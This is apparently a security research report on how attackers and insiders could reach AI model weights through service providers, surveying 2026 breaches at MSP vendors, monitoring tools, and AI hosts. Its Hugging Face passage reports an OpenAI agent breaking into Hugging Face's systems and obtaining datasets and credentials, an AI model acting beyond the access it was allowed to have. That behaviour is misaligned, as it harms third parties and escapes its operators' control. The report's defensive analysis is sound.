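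The access was broad because backup requires it. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), a backup service has to read mailboxes, files and staff directories to copy them, and needs write permission to restore them. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) adds that the ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a tenant. ConnectWise stored the credential, so customers couldn't have leaked it and couldn't replace it, and could only switch the application off.

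Huntress, a security firm that monitors many MSPs and their customers, had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of October 16. By November 11, Security Buzz put the number at nearly 1,000. The true total may be higher. A Huntress analyst told Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*, that the firm had reviewed sign-ins across more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications but could account only for tenants whose logs it could see. A sign-in doesn't prove that the attacker took anything. Robert Cioffi, who runs technology at an MSP in New York State, said that investigators would have to examine each tenant separately and that some MSPs might not know they had a problem.

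Investigators could see about two days of misuse before ConnectWise cut it off. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) dates the first detection to Wednesday, October 14. IntelFusions, using Huntress's data, described activity in one tenant at 03:44 Universal Time on October 15. That was still Wednesday night in the eastern United States, so the two reports may well agree. Later that morning, the attacker moved from tenant to tenant a few seconds apart. The credential must have been stolen before any of this, so two days is the minimum dwell time.

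Huntress warned MSPs about the attack, ConnectWise published its first advisory on October 16, and Jones reported that Microsoft confirmed on October 17 that it was tracking the attack. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed it to Storm-0940, a state-backed group that used an AI agent system called ARTEX to work faster. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress found its own data consistent with that account and described automated tools with a person steering them. This supports Microsoft's account of how the attacker worked more than its attribution. In the Cloud Hopper case, by contrast, PwC UK and BAE Systems thought APT10 needed several teams, each with its own part of the work, to sustain its campaigns.

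On October 17, ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup and two connected services for several thousand MSPs. This revoked the company's access to customers' tenants and made the stolen credential useless. "That does not mean partners are safe," the company's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Burke, because an intruder who has been inside a tenant may have created other accounts there. Customers also lost their backup service while ConnectWise replaced certificates and checked more than 4,000 component services. Four days after the shutdown, the company expected restoration to take several more days.

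A ConnectWise spokesperson told Jones two days after the shutdown, before most of the forensic work had been done, that there was no evidence that the backup data had been compromised. The statement was about the backup copies, but the stolen credential could open the original mailboxes and files. A customer could have had documents stolen from its live account even if every backup was untouched.

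Cioffi's own company, Progressive Computing, escaped the attack. Huntress told it that one of its customers had a SkyKick product that somebody had already disabled. That probably wasn't what saved the customer, because the attacker used a different application. Disabling the product was still good practice, since old applications that nobody uses can keep their permissions for years. Progressive has since started checking every application registered in the tenants it manages and turning off those that nobody needs.

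### MSP Process

Three weeks after the ConnectWise shutdown, attackers abused the application credentials of another vendor, MSP Process. It sells MSPs an AI help desk that answers calls, checks callers' identities and resets passwords. To do this, its application typically has permission to change user accounts and multi-factor settings in the tenants of the MSPs' clients. Those permissions are in one respect more dangerous than a backup service's, because whoever holds them can change who can log in.

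There is much less public evidence about this case. Most of it comes from the technology news site The Stack, which drew on Huntress's timeline and the vendor's messages to customers. Digital Matters relayed The Stack's reporting, but on the evening of November 10 it could find no incident notice from MSP Process, no post on Huntress's blog, and no statement from Sophos, the security company reportedly leading the response.

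The attackers reportedly stole application secrets, administrators' login tokens and lists showing which MSPs managed which clients. MSP Process serves more than 1,000 MSPs, and Huntress found malicious access grants in 47 tenants. That count covers only Huntress's customers. The early figure for ConnectWise also came from one security firm's customers, and it later grew about sixfold.

The attackers tried and failed to log in with application secrets on November 6, so they may already have had some of the vendor's secrets by then. They first succeeded shortly after 10:00 the next day. In one managed service provider's tenant, they were active for nearly four and a half hours, took data, created new accounts and restored accounts that Huntress had disabled. Huntress found the activity, but how long the original theft had gone undiscovered is unknown. On November 7, MSP Process warned its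 customers that anyone with an application's secret could use that application's permissions.

Patrick Leonard, the chief executive, told customers that the breach was "contained" and promised a full account later. The company kept some of its connections to Microsoft's partner system closed to new deployments until the response team confirmed the cleanup. Customers could still be at risk after the vendor contained the breach. In the tenant Huntress described, the attackers had given themselves other ways in, so replacing the vendor's secrets would not have been enough to remove them.

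Investigators can sometimes say more precisely what an intruder took. Jones (2026) reported in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* on a campaign that the security company Todyl believed was the work of a lone attacker with a stockpile of stolen application secrets. The attacker got into 27 organizations, including clients of MSPs, downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items. The article appeared on November 4, before the known MSP Process activity began, and the two campaigns may be unrelated. The detailed count probably reflects good logs, which many of APT10's victims seem to have lacked.

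### From office files to model weights

For an AI developer, the most direct danger from break-ins like these is the theft of research secrets, which are often in emails and office documents. A service that backs up the developer's office accounts may be able to read all of those emails and documents, though its supplier would not usually count as a data center operator.

The nearest counterpart to ConnectWise in a cluster would be a company that backs up checkpoints, since it too would need permission to read everything it copies. But weights are a harder target because an intruder would have to move terabytes. The largest amount of data in the APT10 indictment was hundreds of gigabytes, allegedly taken from more than 45 companies and agencies in an older campaign that prosecutors treated separately from the MSP thefts. PwC UK and BAE Systems found that APT10 took a "high volume" of data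 through MSPs but did not give a figure. These cases show that attackers can enter many companies through one provider and sometimes stay or return for years, but not that anyone has quietly moved a file as large as a leading model's weights this way.

Companies other than the providers detected these intrusions. Ericsson found the HPE connection by investigating its own network, Microsoft spotted Nobelium because it owned the platform, and Huntress found the MSP Process activity because it watches many customers at once. A private training cluster has no company like Microsoft or Huntress comparing logins across thousands of customers, so unless the owner keeps its own record of what its providers' accounts do, the provider whose account the attacker is using may be the only company able to notice.

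## What happened when monitoring and management software was compromised?

An attacker who takes over the software that monitors or manages a company's machines can do as much harm as one who steals a service provider's login. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a network monitoring program, and up to 18,000 organizations downloaded it. In 2026, attackers exploited a series of flaws in a management tool that many MSPs use. In both cases, far fewer break-ins were confirmed than the number of organizations at risk.

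### Why these tools have such broad rights

Management software usually consists of a central server, where administrators work, and a small program on each machine that reports to the server and follows its instructions. The program typically has administrator rights because it needs them to install updates and repair faults, so whoever controls the server also controls the machines. In *Cybersecurity Threat Advisory*, a notice from the security company Barracuda, Beaudet (2026) explained that such tools can install software, run scripts and change settings on many machines. These are the product's normal functions, so an intruder who controls the server can use them without breaking into each machine.

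Software that only monitors could, in principle, work with read-only access. In practice, it often has logins to the devices it checks and runs on a server connected to much of the network, which makes it a good starting point for a spy.

Attackers can get control of monitoring and management software by tampering with an update or by exploiting a flaw. In the first case, the attacker alters the software before the vendor sends it out. Customers then receive malicious code from a company they trust, and those who update promptly get it first. In the second case, the attacker uses a mistake in genuine software that customers already run. The attacker has to reach each customer's server, and the vendor's next update normally fixes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers or the public learn of before the vendor has a fix.

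Malicious code in an update usually needs instructions from outside, so it helps to limit what the software can contact. Restricting access to the software and updating it quickly help more against a flaw in the software itself.

### SolarWinds: a tampered update

SolarWinds makes a network monitoring program called Orion. Attackers sent tampered Orion updates to its customers between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reported that about 18,000 of the company's 300,000 customers downloaded them. US agencies said the attackers were probably Russian, and Russia denied any connection.

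Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that the spying went unnoticed for almost nine months. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the malicious code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. The US Department of Homeland Security then issued an emergency warning to users to disconnect the software. As in the Cloud Hopper case, a customer rather than the supplier discovered the attack.

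The number of downloads greatly overstates the number of break-ins. In a joint statement in January 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) and other agencies said that the attackers had gone further into the systems of "a much smaller number" of customers, including fewer than ten federal agencies. CyberScoop later reported that the attackers had breached at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the malicious code.

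These figures differ slightly, perhaps because CyberScoop's count seems to include victims that the attackers reached through other software. On either count, the attackers pursued fewer than 1% of the organizations that downloaded the update. They still stole thousands of US officials' emails, and cleanup costs had already reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Newshub's *SolarWinds hackers could have been halted by simple security measure* (2021), a Reuters report.

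The number was low partly because the attackers were selective, but also because they couldn't reach many of the 18,000 organizations. SolarWinds said some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. The Record reported that others installed it on networks with no internet connection, where the malicious code couldn't contact the attackers' server.

Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether agencies could have stopped the attack by blocking outgoing connections from their Orion servers. In a reply dated June 3, 2021, CISA agreed that this "would have neutralized the malware." CISA also wrote that some victims' networks had blocked the connection attempts and "had no follow-on exploitation," as quoted in Security Magazine's *CISA believes SolarWinds attack could have been prevented with simple countermeasures*.

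The lack of follow-on exploitation is weak evidence that the firewall worked, because the attackers also left most of the unblocked networks alone. The blocked connection attempts are much stronger evidence, because they suggest that the malicious code was running and trying to contact its controllers, and that the firewall stopped it. This is about as close to a natural experiment as public accounts of such attacks provide, though it tested the defense against only one piece of malicious code.

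CISA had reservations about making this a general rule. It told Wyden that blocking doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and that some agencies may not be able to operate that way. Security experts who spoke to SC Magazine argued that blocking connections would not have been enough to keep the attackers out, and that an organization would need many separate firewall rules. These objections are reasonable, particularly since this group had other ways into networks.

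Blocking Orion's internet connections, though, seems to have had few drawbacks. Wyden says the chief executive of SolarWinds told the senator's office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown servers on the internet, and that even contact with SolarWinds' own website added little. According to Security Magazine, the advice to restrict such connections was already a decade old.

### N-able N-central: a series of flaws

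N-central is a remote monitoring and management (RMM) product made by the software company N-able. Managed service providers (MSPs) and the IT departments of large companies use it to manage computers and network equipment, according to the Australian government's cybersecurity center (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Customers can run N-central on their own servers or use a version hosted by N-able.

N-able released hotfixes, or urgent updates, for N-central in August, September and November 2026. The company's *N-central Security Update* (2026) gives its timeline for August. The security companies Huntress and Rapid7 follow the case into September in *Rapid Response* (2026) and *CVE-2026-18577* (2026), respectively. Mascellino's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (2026) and Arghire's *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication* (2026) cover the November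 events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 31 | N-able detects an attacker using an unknown flaw at a customer | N-able |
| August 1 | N-able issues its first public guidance | N-able |
| August 2 | N-able releases Hotfix 1 | N-able |
| August 6 | N-able finds a related way in and releases Hotfix 2 the same day | N-able |
| September 4 | Huntress begins investigating a break-in at a customer whose N-central server was fully up to date | Huntress |
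| September 5 | N-able releases Hotfix 3 for two more flaws | Huntress |
| September 5 or 6 | N-able releases Hotfix 4 for another flaw, with the highest possible severity score | Rapid7; Huntress |
| September 8 | CISA adds that flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting | Rapid7 |
| November 9 | A researcher publishes 33 alleged flaws, and N-able takes the hosted service offline | Mascellino |
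| November 10 | N-able releases a hotfix that covers seven flaws and turns off remote control | Mascellino |
| By November 11 | The hosted service is back online | Mascellino |
| By November 13 | Attackers exploit another flaw within hours of its publication | Arghire |
| By November 19 | N-able has released a further hotfix, but remote control is still off | Beaudet |

The first flaw let attackers into a customer's N-central server as administrators without logging in. They then used N-central's remote-control feature to open sessions on the machines it managed. N-able's first *N-central Security Update* (2026), on August 1, urged customers to move to the then-current version. That advice was inadequate because, as Huntress reported, the flaw also affected versions that had at first seemed safe.

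Few victims are publicly known. N-able said the attack affected a "limited number" of customers. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many customers that was or how many of their clients' devices the attackers had reached. Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* (2026) found one compromised organization among Sophos' customers and no evidence of widespread break-ins. Huntress saw one victim at first and several by August 3, but no broad campaign.

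These counts cover only each security company's own customers, so the real total is probably higher, as it was in the ConnectWise case. Still, nothing published suggests that attackers broke into a large share of N-central servers. ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central* cited a September count of nearly 1,500 N-central servers that attackers could reach from the internet, though most may never have been breached. But one MSP's server can manage the machines of many clients, so even a few break-ins could affect a lot of businesses.

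Customers had little time to update. Shortly after midnight on August 3, US Eastern time, 55.6% of the cloud-hosted servers Huntress could check still lacked the hotfix from the day before. About three hours later, according to Sophos's timings, an attacker broke into the organization Sophos was monitoring. By early that afternoon, almost all the cloud-hosted servers had the hotfix, compared with about 71% of those that customers hosted themselves. N-able updates its hosted service without waiting for customers to act, which is a point in favor of outsourcing.

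**Updating didn't remove the intruders.** A hotfix repairs the N-central server, but by the time customers installed it, attackers could already be on the machines that the server managed. N-able found that they had set up outbound connections from those machines that would keep working after they lost access to N-central. They had also created new accounts and reset existing ones. At the organization Sophos described, the intruder reached a backup server and other important machines, reset several administrators' passwords, and installed other remote-access programs, and so no longer needed N-central.

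N-able told customers that Hotfix 2 closed the flaw but "does not remove a threat actor who may already be present." It told anyone who had installed either hotfix more than a few days late to assume a break-in and review every account, even if N-able's scanning tool found nothing. The tool looked only for known signs of this attack, so it could miss an intruder who had left different ones.

In September, Huntress asked the internet company Cloudflare to shut down the attackers' lasting connections, which ran through its service. If that worked, it would have closed this route into every victim's systems at once, including those of victims who didn't know they had been attacked, but it would not have removed the extra accounts and remote-access programs.

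The break-in that Huntress began investigating on September 4 showed another limit of updating, because the customer had installed every available hotfix. Huntress found a way to break into the latest version and shared it with N-able, which released Hotfix 3 the next day. Hotfix 4 followed within hours, over the US Labor Day weekend, after an independent researcher reported another flaw. Jones (2026) pointed out in *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw* that it was the fourth hotfix in a row.

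N-able gave conflicting accounts of whether attackers had used the last of these flaws. Its incident page said they had, but its release notes said it had no confirmation of this in customers' working systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *N-able security advisory (AV26-885)* (2026) repeated the incident page's account, and CISA's listing, which requires evidence of exploitation, also supports it. N-able's September *N-central Security Update* reported no confirmed exploitation of the two flaws in Hotfix 3.

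Huntress could not determine which flaw had let the attacker into its customer's server. N-central keeps only limited logs on the server itself, and newer entries had overwritten the relevant ones. Huntress also observed that N-central servers often don't run the security software that companies put on their other machines, because N-able supplies N-central as a self-contained system. As a result, the server that can control all the others may be among the least monitored.

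N-able presented its detection of the attack on July 31 as proof that continuous monitoring works. That seems fair, but the detection came from a separate monitoring service that N-able also sells, and customers without such a service had no reason to expect the same warning. Sophos reported that N-able also dated the start of the attacks to July 31. Since that was the day N-able first noticed them, earlier break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

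On November 9, a researcher named Sean Bales published 33 alleged flaws in N-central, with code demonstrating them. He confirmed to Mascellino that he had not told N-able about any of them beforehand, and argued that publication forces vendors to fix problems as fast as possible. John Pagliuca, N-able's chief executive, replied that publication "hands attackers a head start."

Events in the following days supported Pagliuca's side, at least in the short term. Attackers tried the flaws overnight on decoy servers set up by the security company WatchTowr. N-able's first November hotfix covered seven numbered flaws, but N-able didn't explain how they matched the 33 on Bales's list. According to *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026), the company had fixed the flaws that attackers could exploit without a login. Bales could answer that N-able released the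 hotfix within a day, and that attackers had found serious flaws in August and September without his help.

N-able took its hosted service offline as a precaution and told customers who ran their own servers to keep them off until they had updated them. Attackers can't get into a server that is off, so the shutdown very likely prevented some break-ins, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. The decoys can't provide one, because they record attempts on themselves, not break-ins at customers. Beaudet's notice described real attacks that used N-central flaws to install cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computing power to make money for the attacker.

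The shutdown also had drawbacks. Huntress had warned in August that an MSP that turns off N-central loses its overview of clients' machines and its means of updating and remotely accessing them, possibly when it needs these most. The hosted service was back within about two days, but customers went without N-central's built-in remote control for more than a week. On November 20, *N-able Blames Service Disruption on Cyberattack* (Arghire, 2026) reported a later cyberattack on N-able's email security services. That attack involved different products, so it does not belong in the N-central count.

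### What the cases imply for an AI cluster

Orion and N-central are mostly tools for office networks, and no published account of either case reports that the product was used in an AI cluster. Administrators run clusters with other tools, such as Slurm, Kubernetes and BMCs, and flaws in N-central are not evidence of flaws in those. A breach of monitoring software at the hosting company Rackspace is more relevant to data center operations.

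An office tool could still put a cluster at risk indirectly. The engineers who look after a cluster have ordinary work computers, which an MSP may manage with a product like N-central. If an engineer logs in to the cluster from a computer that an intruder controls, the intruder may be able to misuse the login. A model's owner may know which tools its cluster operator uses in the data hall but not which ones are on the laptops of the operator's subcontractors.

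SolarWinds is the more relevant case for monitoring software. A tampered update to NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, could let it do more than read machine data, unless something outside the program prevents this. The published source code protects only customers who check that the program they are running was built from it.

Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to NVIDIA's cloud, so blocking all its outgoing connections would defeat its purpose. The owner could instead allow connections only to that cloud. This would stop malicious code that has to contact an attacker's own server, as the code in Orion did, but would help less against an attacker who had also broken into NVIDIA's cloud. Such rules should be easier to apply in a training cluster than in a government department because nobody needs to use the cluster to read email or browse the web, although the owner still has to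 bring in data and software.

N-central is a closer match for job schedulers and BMC consoles, which also control many machines from one place. If an intruder got into one of them, fixing the flaw would not remove anything already left on the servers. Operators can wipe and reinstall a cluster's servers more easily than an MSP can its clients' office computers, because the servers are nearly identical and mostly keep their important data elsewhere. Tampered firmware could still survive a reinstall.

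Shutting down management software in an emergency would be a harder decision in a cluster. Office computers keep working without N-central, at least for a while. A training run might also continue without its management tools, but hardware fails so often in the largest clusters that somebody would soon need those tools to replace a server and restart from a checkpoint. An outside operator that turned them off could waste a great deal of the model owner's computing time, so it might hesitate to act on a warning alone. N-able shut down its own service on the day the flaws became public, but a cluster operator would probably want the owner's permission first. Unless the two had agreed on this in advance, an intruder could take advantage of the delay.

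## What have breaches at data center and AI hosting companies shown?

Breaches at companies that run data centers or host AI models have mostly exposed customers' logins, lists of machines, internal documents and the text that users send, rather than the models themselves. The main exception is the October 2026 breach at Fireworks, in which attackers accessed customers' unfinished models. The older cases come from ordinary data center and cloud companies, but AI clusters depend on the same kinds of portals, monitoring servers and consoles.

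### GDS and ST Telemedia: who may enter the building

GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore are two of Asia's largest data center landlords. In February 2023, Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained email addresses and passwords for both companies' customer-support websites. The thefts affected about 2,000 customers, and the stolen logins included some from Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg drew on documents from Resecurity, a security company that had infiltrated the hacking group.

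The hackers had the logins for more than a year before offering them for sale in January 2023. Both data center companies made customers change their passwords that month. By then, according to Resecurity, the hackers had logged in to the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main foreign exchange trading platform. Nobody has shown that they got into a building or a customer's servers.

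GDS confirmed that hackers had breached a support website in 2021. It said the site handled only minor matters, such as maintenance reports and equipment deliveries, and that its staff typically confirmed requests offline. ST Telemedia said it had found no evidence that anyone broke into its portal that year, and described the logins as a partial, outdated list for a ticketing tool. Both companies said the logins posed no risk to customers' IT systems or data.

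Those replies mostly address hacking, but the customers were worried about visitors. Executives at four affected American companies told Bloomberg that the danger was serious because customers use these websites to control who may physically approach their equipment. GDS's offline confirmation is the relevant safeguard, but the company says only that it "typically" happens. A false entry on a visitor list could put a stranger next to the disks holding a model's weights, leaving encryption as the main remaining protection.

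### Rackspace: a map of the machines

Rackspace, an American hosting company, monitored its systems with software from another vendor, ScienceLogic. In September 2024, attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in a third-party utility bundled with that software and got into three of Rackspace's internal monitoring servers.

According to The Register's report on Rackspace's letter to customers, the servers held customers' account names and numbers, usernames, device names and identifiers, and internet addresses. They also held encrypted credentials for Rackspace's monitoring programs, which the company replaced as a precaution. Rackspace described the exposed material as limited monitoring information and did not report that the attackers had reached customers' hosted machines. Customers could not use their monitoring dashboards while the company dealt with the breach.

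The encrypted credentials were potentially the most serious loss, but they were useful only if the attackers could decrypt them before Rackspace made the changes. The flaw was in a utility two suppliers away from the customers, who would have had little reason to know the utility existed.

### Cloudflare: the console that refused

Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and protects other companies' internet traffic. In February 2024, it published an unusually detailed account of a November 2023 intrusion that it said was probably carried out by a state attacker.

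The intruder got into Cloudflare's systems with one access token and three service-account credentials stolen in an earlier breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Cloudflare had replaced many credentials after that breach, but not these four, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. The intruder had access from November 14. Cloudflare's security team noticed on November 23 and cut off the last access the next day.

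In those ten days the intruder read internal wiki pages and bug reports and viewed 120 of Cloudflare's nearly 12,000 code repositories. The company treated 76 of them as stolen. Many of these covered how it configured its network, managed remote access and made backups. A similar theft from an AI developer would expose technical secrets and help the intruder prepare a second attempt.

The intruder also tried to get into a console server, a machine for administering other machines, at a data center in São Paulo that Cloudflare had not yet put into service, but every attempt failed. Cloudflare admitted that it was not enforcing one of its access rules there, but the server still denied access. The company found no effect on customers' data or its global network, and credited this to its access controls, firewall rules and the physical security keys its staff use to log in.

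The intruder failed to get into Cloudflare's São Paulo data center, but the company still carried out an extensive cleanup. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, whose specialists found nothing, and replaced it anyway. Much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on the response until January 5. The company did not publish the cost. A company training a large model would probably find it very hard to reinstall every machine in response to a failed login.

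### Fireworks: unfinished models and customers' keys

Fireworks never explicitly said that the "incomplete models" in its November notice included weights. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, listed model weights among the affected data, as did 杨. Both relied on Fireworks' disclosure, so neither report confirms the other.

This reading is natural because a model under development consists mostly of its weights. The attackers could therefore very probably access some customers' private weights. 杨's article leaves unclear whether they copied them, since a heading describes the weights as leaked but the text below lists them only as illegally accessed data.

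The second intrusion is more instructive for data center operations. The attackers got in through the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran what the company, quoted by Greig, called an "unauthorized workload" on them. Someone who can run a program on a machine that holds models has much of what they would need to steal the weights. Fireworks detected the intrusion on the day the program ran, according to 杨, and saw no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after October 25. Detection still came too late to protect the customers' data. A person familiar with the matter told the Bloomberg reporters in Claims Journal that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

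The company's first assessment was too optimistic. On October 9 it reported access to stored secrets but no sign that account or model data had leaked. Notion, a customer, also received a first report that understated the breach. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after that. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customers' data might be involved, and two days later it supplied the final set, which included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label linking them to a person or company.

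Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its live service, which does not store them by default. This need not contradict Notion's account, because the exposed transcripts came from Notion's use of Fireworks to sort chats into categories for a feature called Insights. A promise not to store live traffic may not cover datasets that a customer provides for another purpose.

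Other customers suffered because Fireworks held keys to *their* systems. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's summary of the companies' notices, described two such cases:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker with Fireworks' valid credentials read driver's license data there, and Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to storage containing records of its coding agents' work. Some records contained credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's store of add-ons.

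At least 7,870 people in three states were affected by the Uber breach, according to state filings cited in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks and had found no misuse of the stolen data. The case resembles the MSP breaches because the customer's alarms did not flag a supplier's genuine login. A model owner that lets a host fetch weights from the owner's storage would face a similar risk, and the key to that storage could be worth more to a thief than anything on the host's machines.

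Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and restricted the connections between its networks. It also moved some training jobs into an isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves. The last measure inconveniences customers, but it closes one route by which large files can leave.

The attackers' apparent motive may explain why nobody has reported a sale of the unfinished models. Greig cited Google's incident responders, who found that criminals who hijack access to AI models had run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day at some victims, and as much as $1 million in total. Stolen access is easy to sell, but few buyers would want a half-trained model built for one company's internal task. The next intruder might be a competitor who wants the model itself, however.

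### Other break-ins at AI hosts

On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, to take control of a server at NEAR AI. The company sells a service in which hardware is supposed to keep users' requests private. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) confirmed that the intruder had downloaded account details of about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. The intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations or uploaded files in its private chat product.

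The intruder at NEAR AI got closer to a model in use than any other outsider in these cases, because they controlled a server that was answering requests. NEAR AI did not list any weights among its losses, but the same flaw in a server running a private model could have done much more harm.

After the July break-in by OpenAI's agent, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. A host of open models should check for tampering first, because thousands of people may download an altered copy. Hugging Face had detected the agent by July 16, when it published its account. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI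 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The Dragos study: two million marked prompts

All of these cases became public because a company noticed a break-in or a researcher found stolen logins for sale. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, looked for breaches that the hosts had missed. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how he planted nearly two million prompts with AI services and waited for somebody to use what was in them.

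Between July and November 2026, the team sent prompts that each contained unique web links and canary tokens, which are credentials that serve only as an alarm. The tokens were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. No honest recipient had a reason to log in with them, so a login showed that somebody had read the prompt, and the team could tell from the key which prompt it was.

In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) reported that attackers had been stealing data from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. The hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time,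 so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Three is a minimum, because an attacker who copied prompts but never used the keys or links, or who recognized them as bait, would have gone undetected. The count also can't be used to estimate a rate for the industry, because Dragos chose popular services rather than a random sample.

On November 1, one of the attackers began using ARTEX, the AI tool that Microsoft had linked to a state-backed group in the ConnectWise case. Using the same tool is weak evidence that the same group was involved, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who breaks into AI hosts is a criminal looking for free computing power.

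Some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, which means the host agrees not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The setting limits what an intruder can find in old records, but the host still has to read each new request to answer it.

Dragos also found leaks that involved no break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. Some sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Taiwanese news digest, adds that a Chinese AI lab's systems had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention.

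Dragos did not name the lab, but on November 24 the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had been extracting links from some forwarded requests and visiting some of those links automatically. It turned off the monitoring for the routes it had identified and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the link visits, MiniMax found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked. If this account is correct, a tool meant to protect the service was breaking customers' privacy settings, which is a different problem from theft and needs a different remedy.

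OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many hosts, acted on the findings within days. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which hosts offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the digest's English version, noted that OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by December 1. They may not be the three that Dragos found had been breached.

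The AI host Together AI disclosed that one of its own coding agents had published a credential by mistake, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The credential opened a private store of customer prompts that the company had collected for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July. An intruder downloaded the prompts, along with five of the researchers' decoy credentials. The intruder did not need to break into the servers running the models, and access to the store would not have provided the models' weights.

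A host can lose prompts without losing model weights. Prompts pass through forwarding services, logs and test collections that never hold a model, and a few stolen lines of text can be valuable, whereas part of a weight file is usually of little use. The Dragos study is therefore good evidence that intruders can stay inside AI hosts for months unnoticed, but weak evidence about how many of them could have copied a model. Its method is also hard to apply to stolen weights, because a stolen key exposes the thief when they log in with it, while a thief can run stolen weights on private machines without contacting anyone.

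## What have insiders and contractors done with trusted access?

Employees have stolen from systems they were hired to run, and contractors have sold their access or given it away to a persuasive caller. Outsiders have also taken over the accounts of workers who did nothing wrong.

These cases can look alike in a log because each involves a genuine login, but they call for different defenses. Background checks may keep out a dishonest applicant, but they don't prevent a criminal from hijacking an honest person's account. Stronger login checks make hijacking harder, but they don't stop the account's rightful user from misusing it. Limiting what an account can do helps in both cases because the limits apply to whoever is using it.

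### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centers, where the company trains its own AI models and rents out machines to other developers. Google employed him directly, so he was an ordinary insider with respect to its own models, but for the developers renting its machines, he was an employee of an outside operator.

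According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that the government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

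The charges grouped the secrets into seven categories, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold those and other companies' chips, the software that divides work among thousands of chips, and a network card that moves data quickly between servers. None of the categories was model weights. At most, the documents might have helped somebody build and run a cluster.

It is disputed how much the 105 documents would have helped. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, testified that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could copy the system, or even parts of it, from them, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. The jury evidently accepted that the documents were trade secrets, but a document can be valuable to a competitor without containing everything needed to copy the system.

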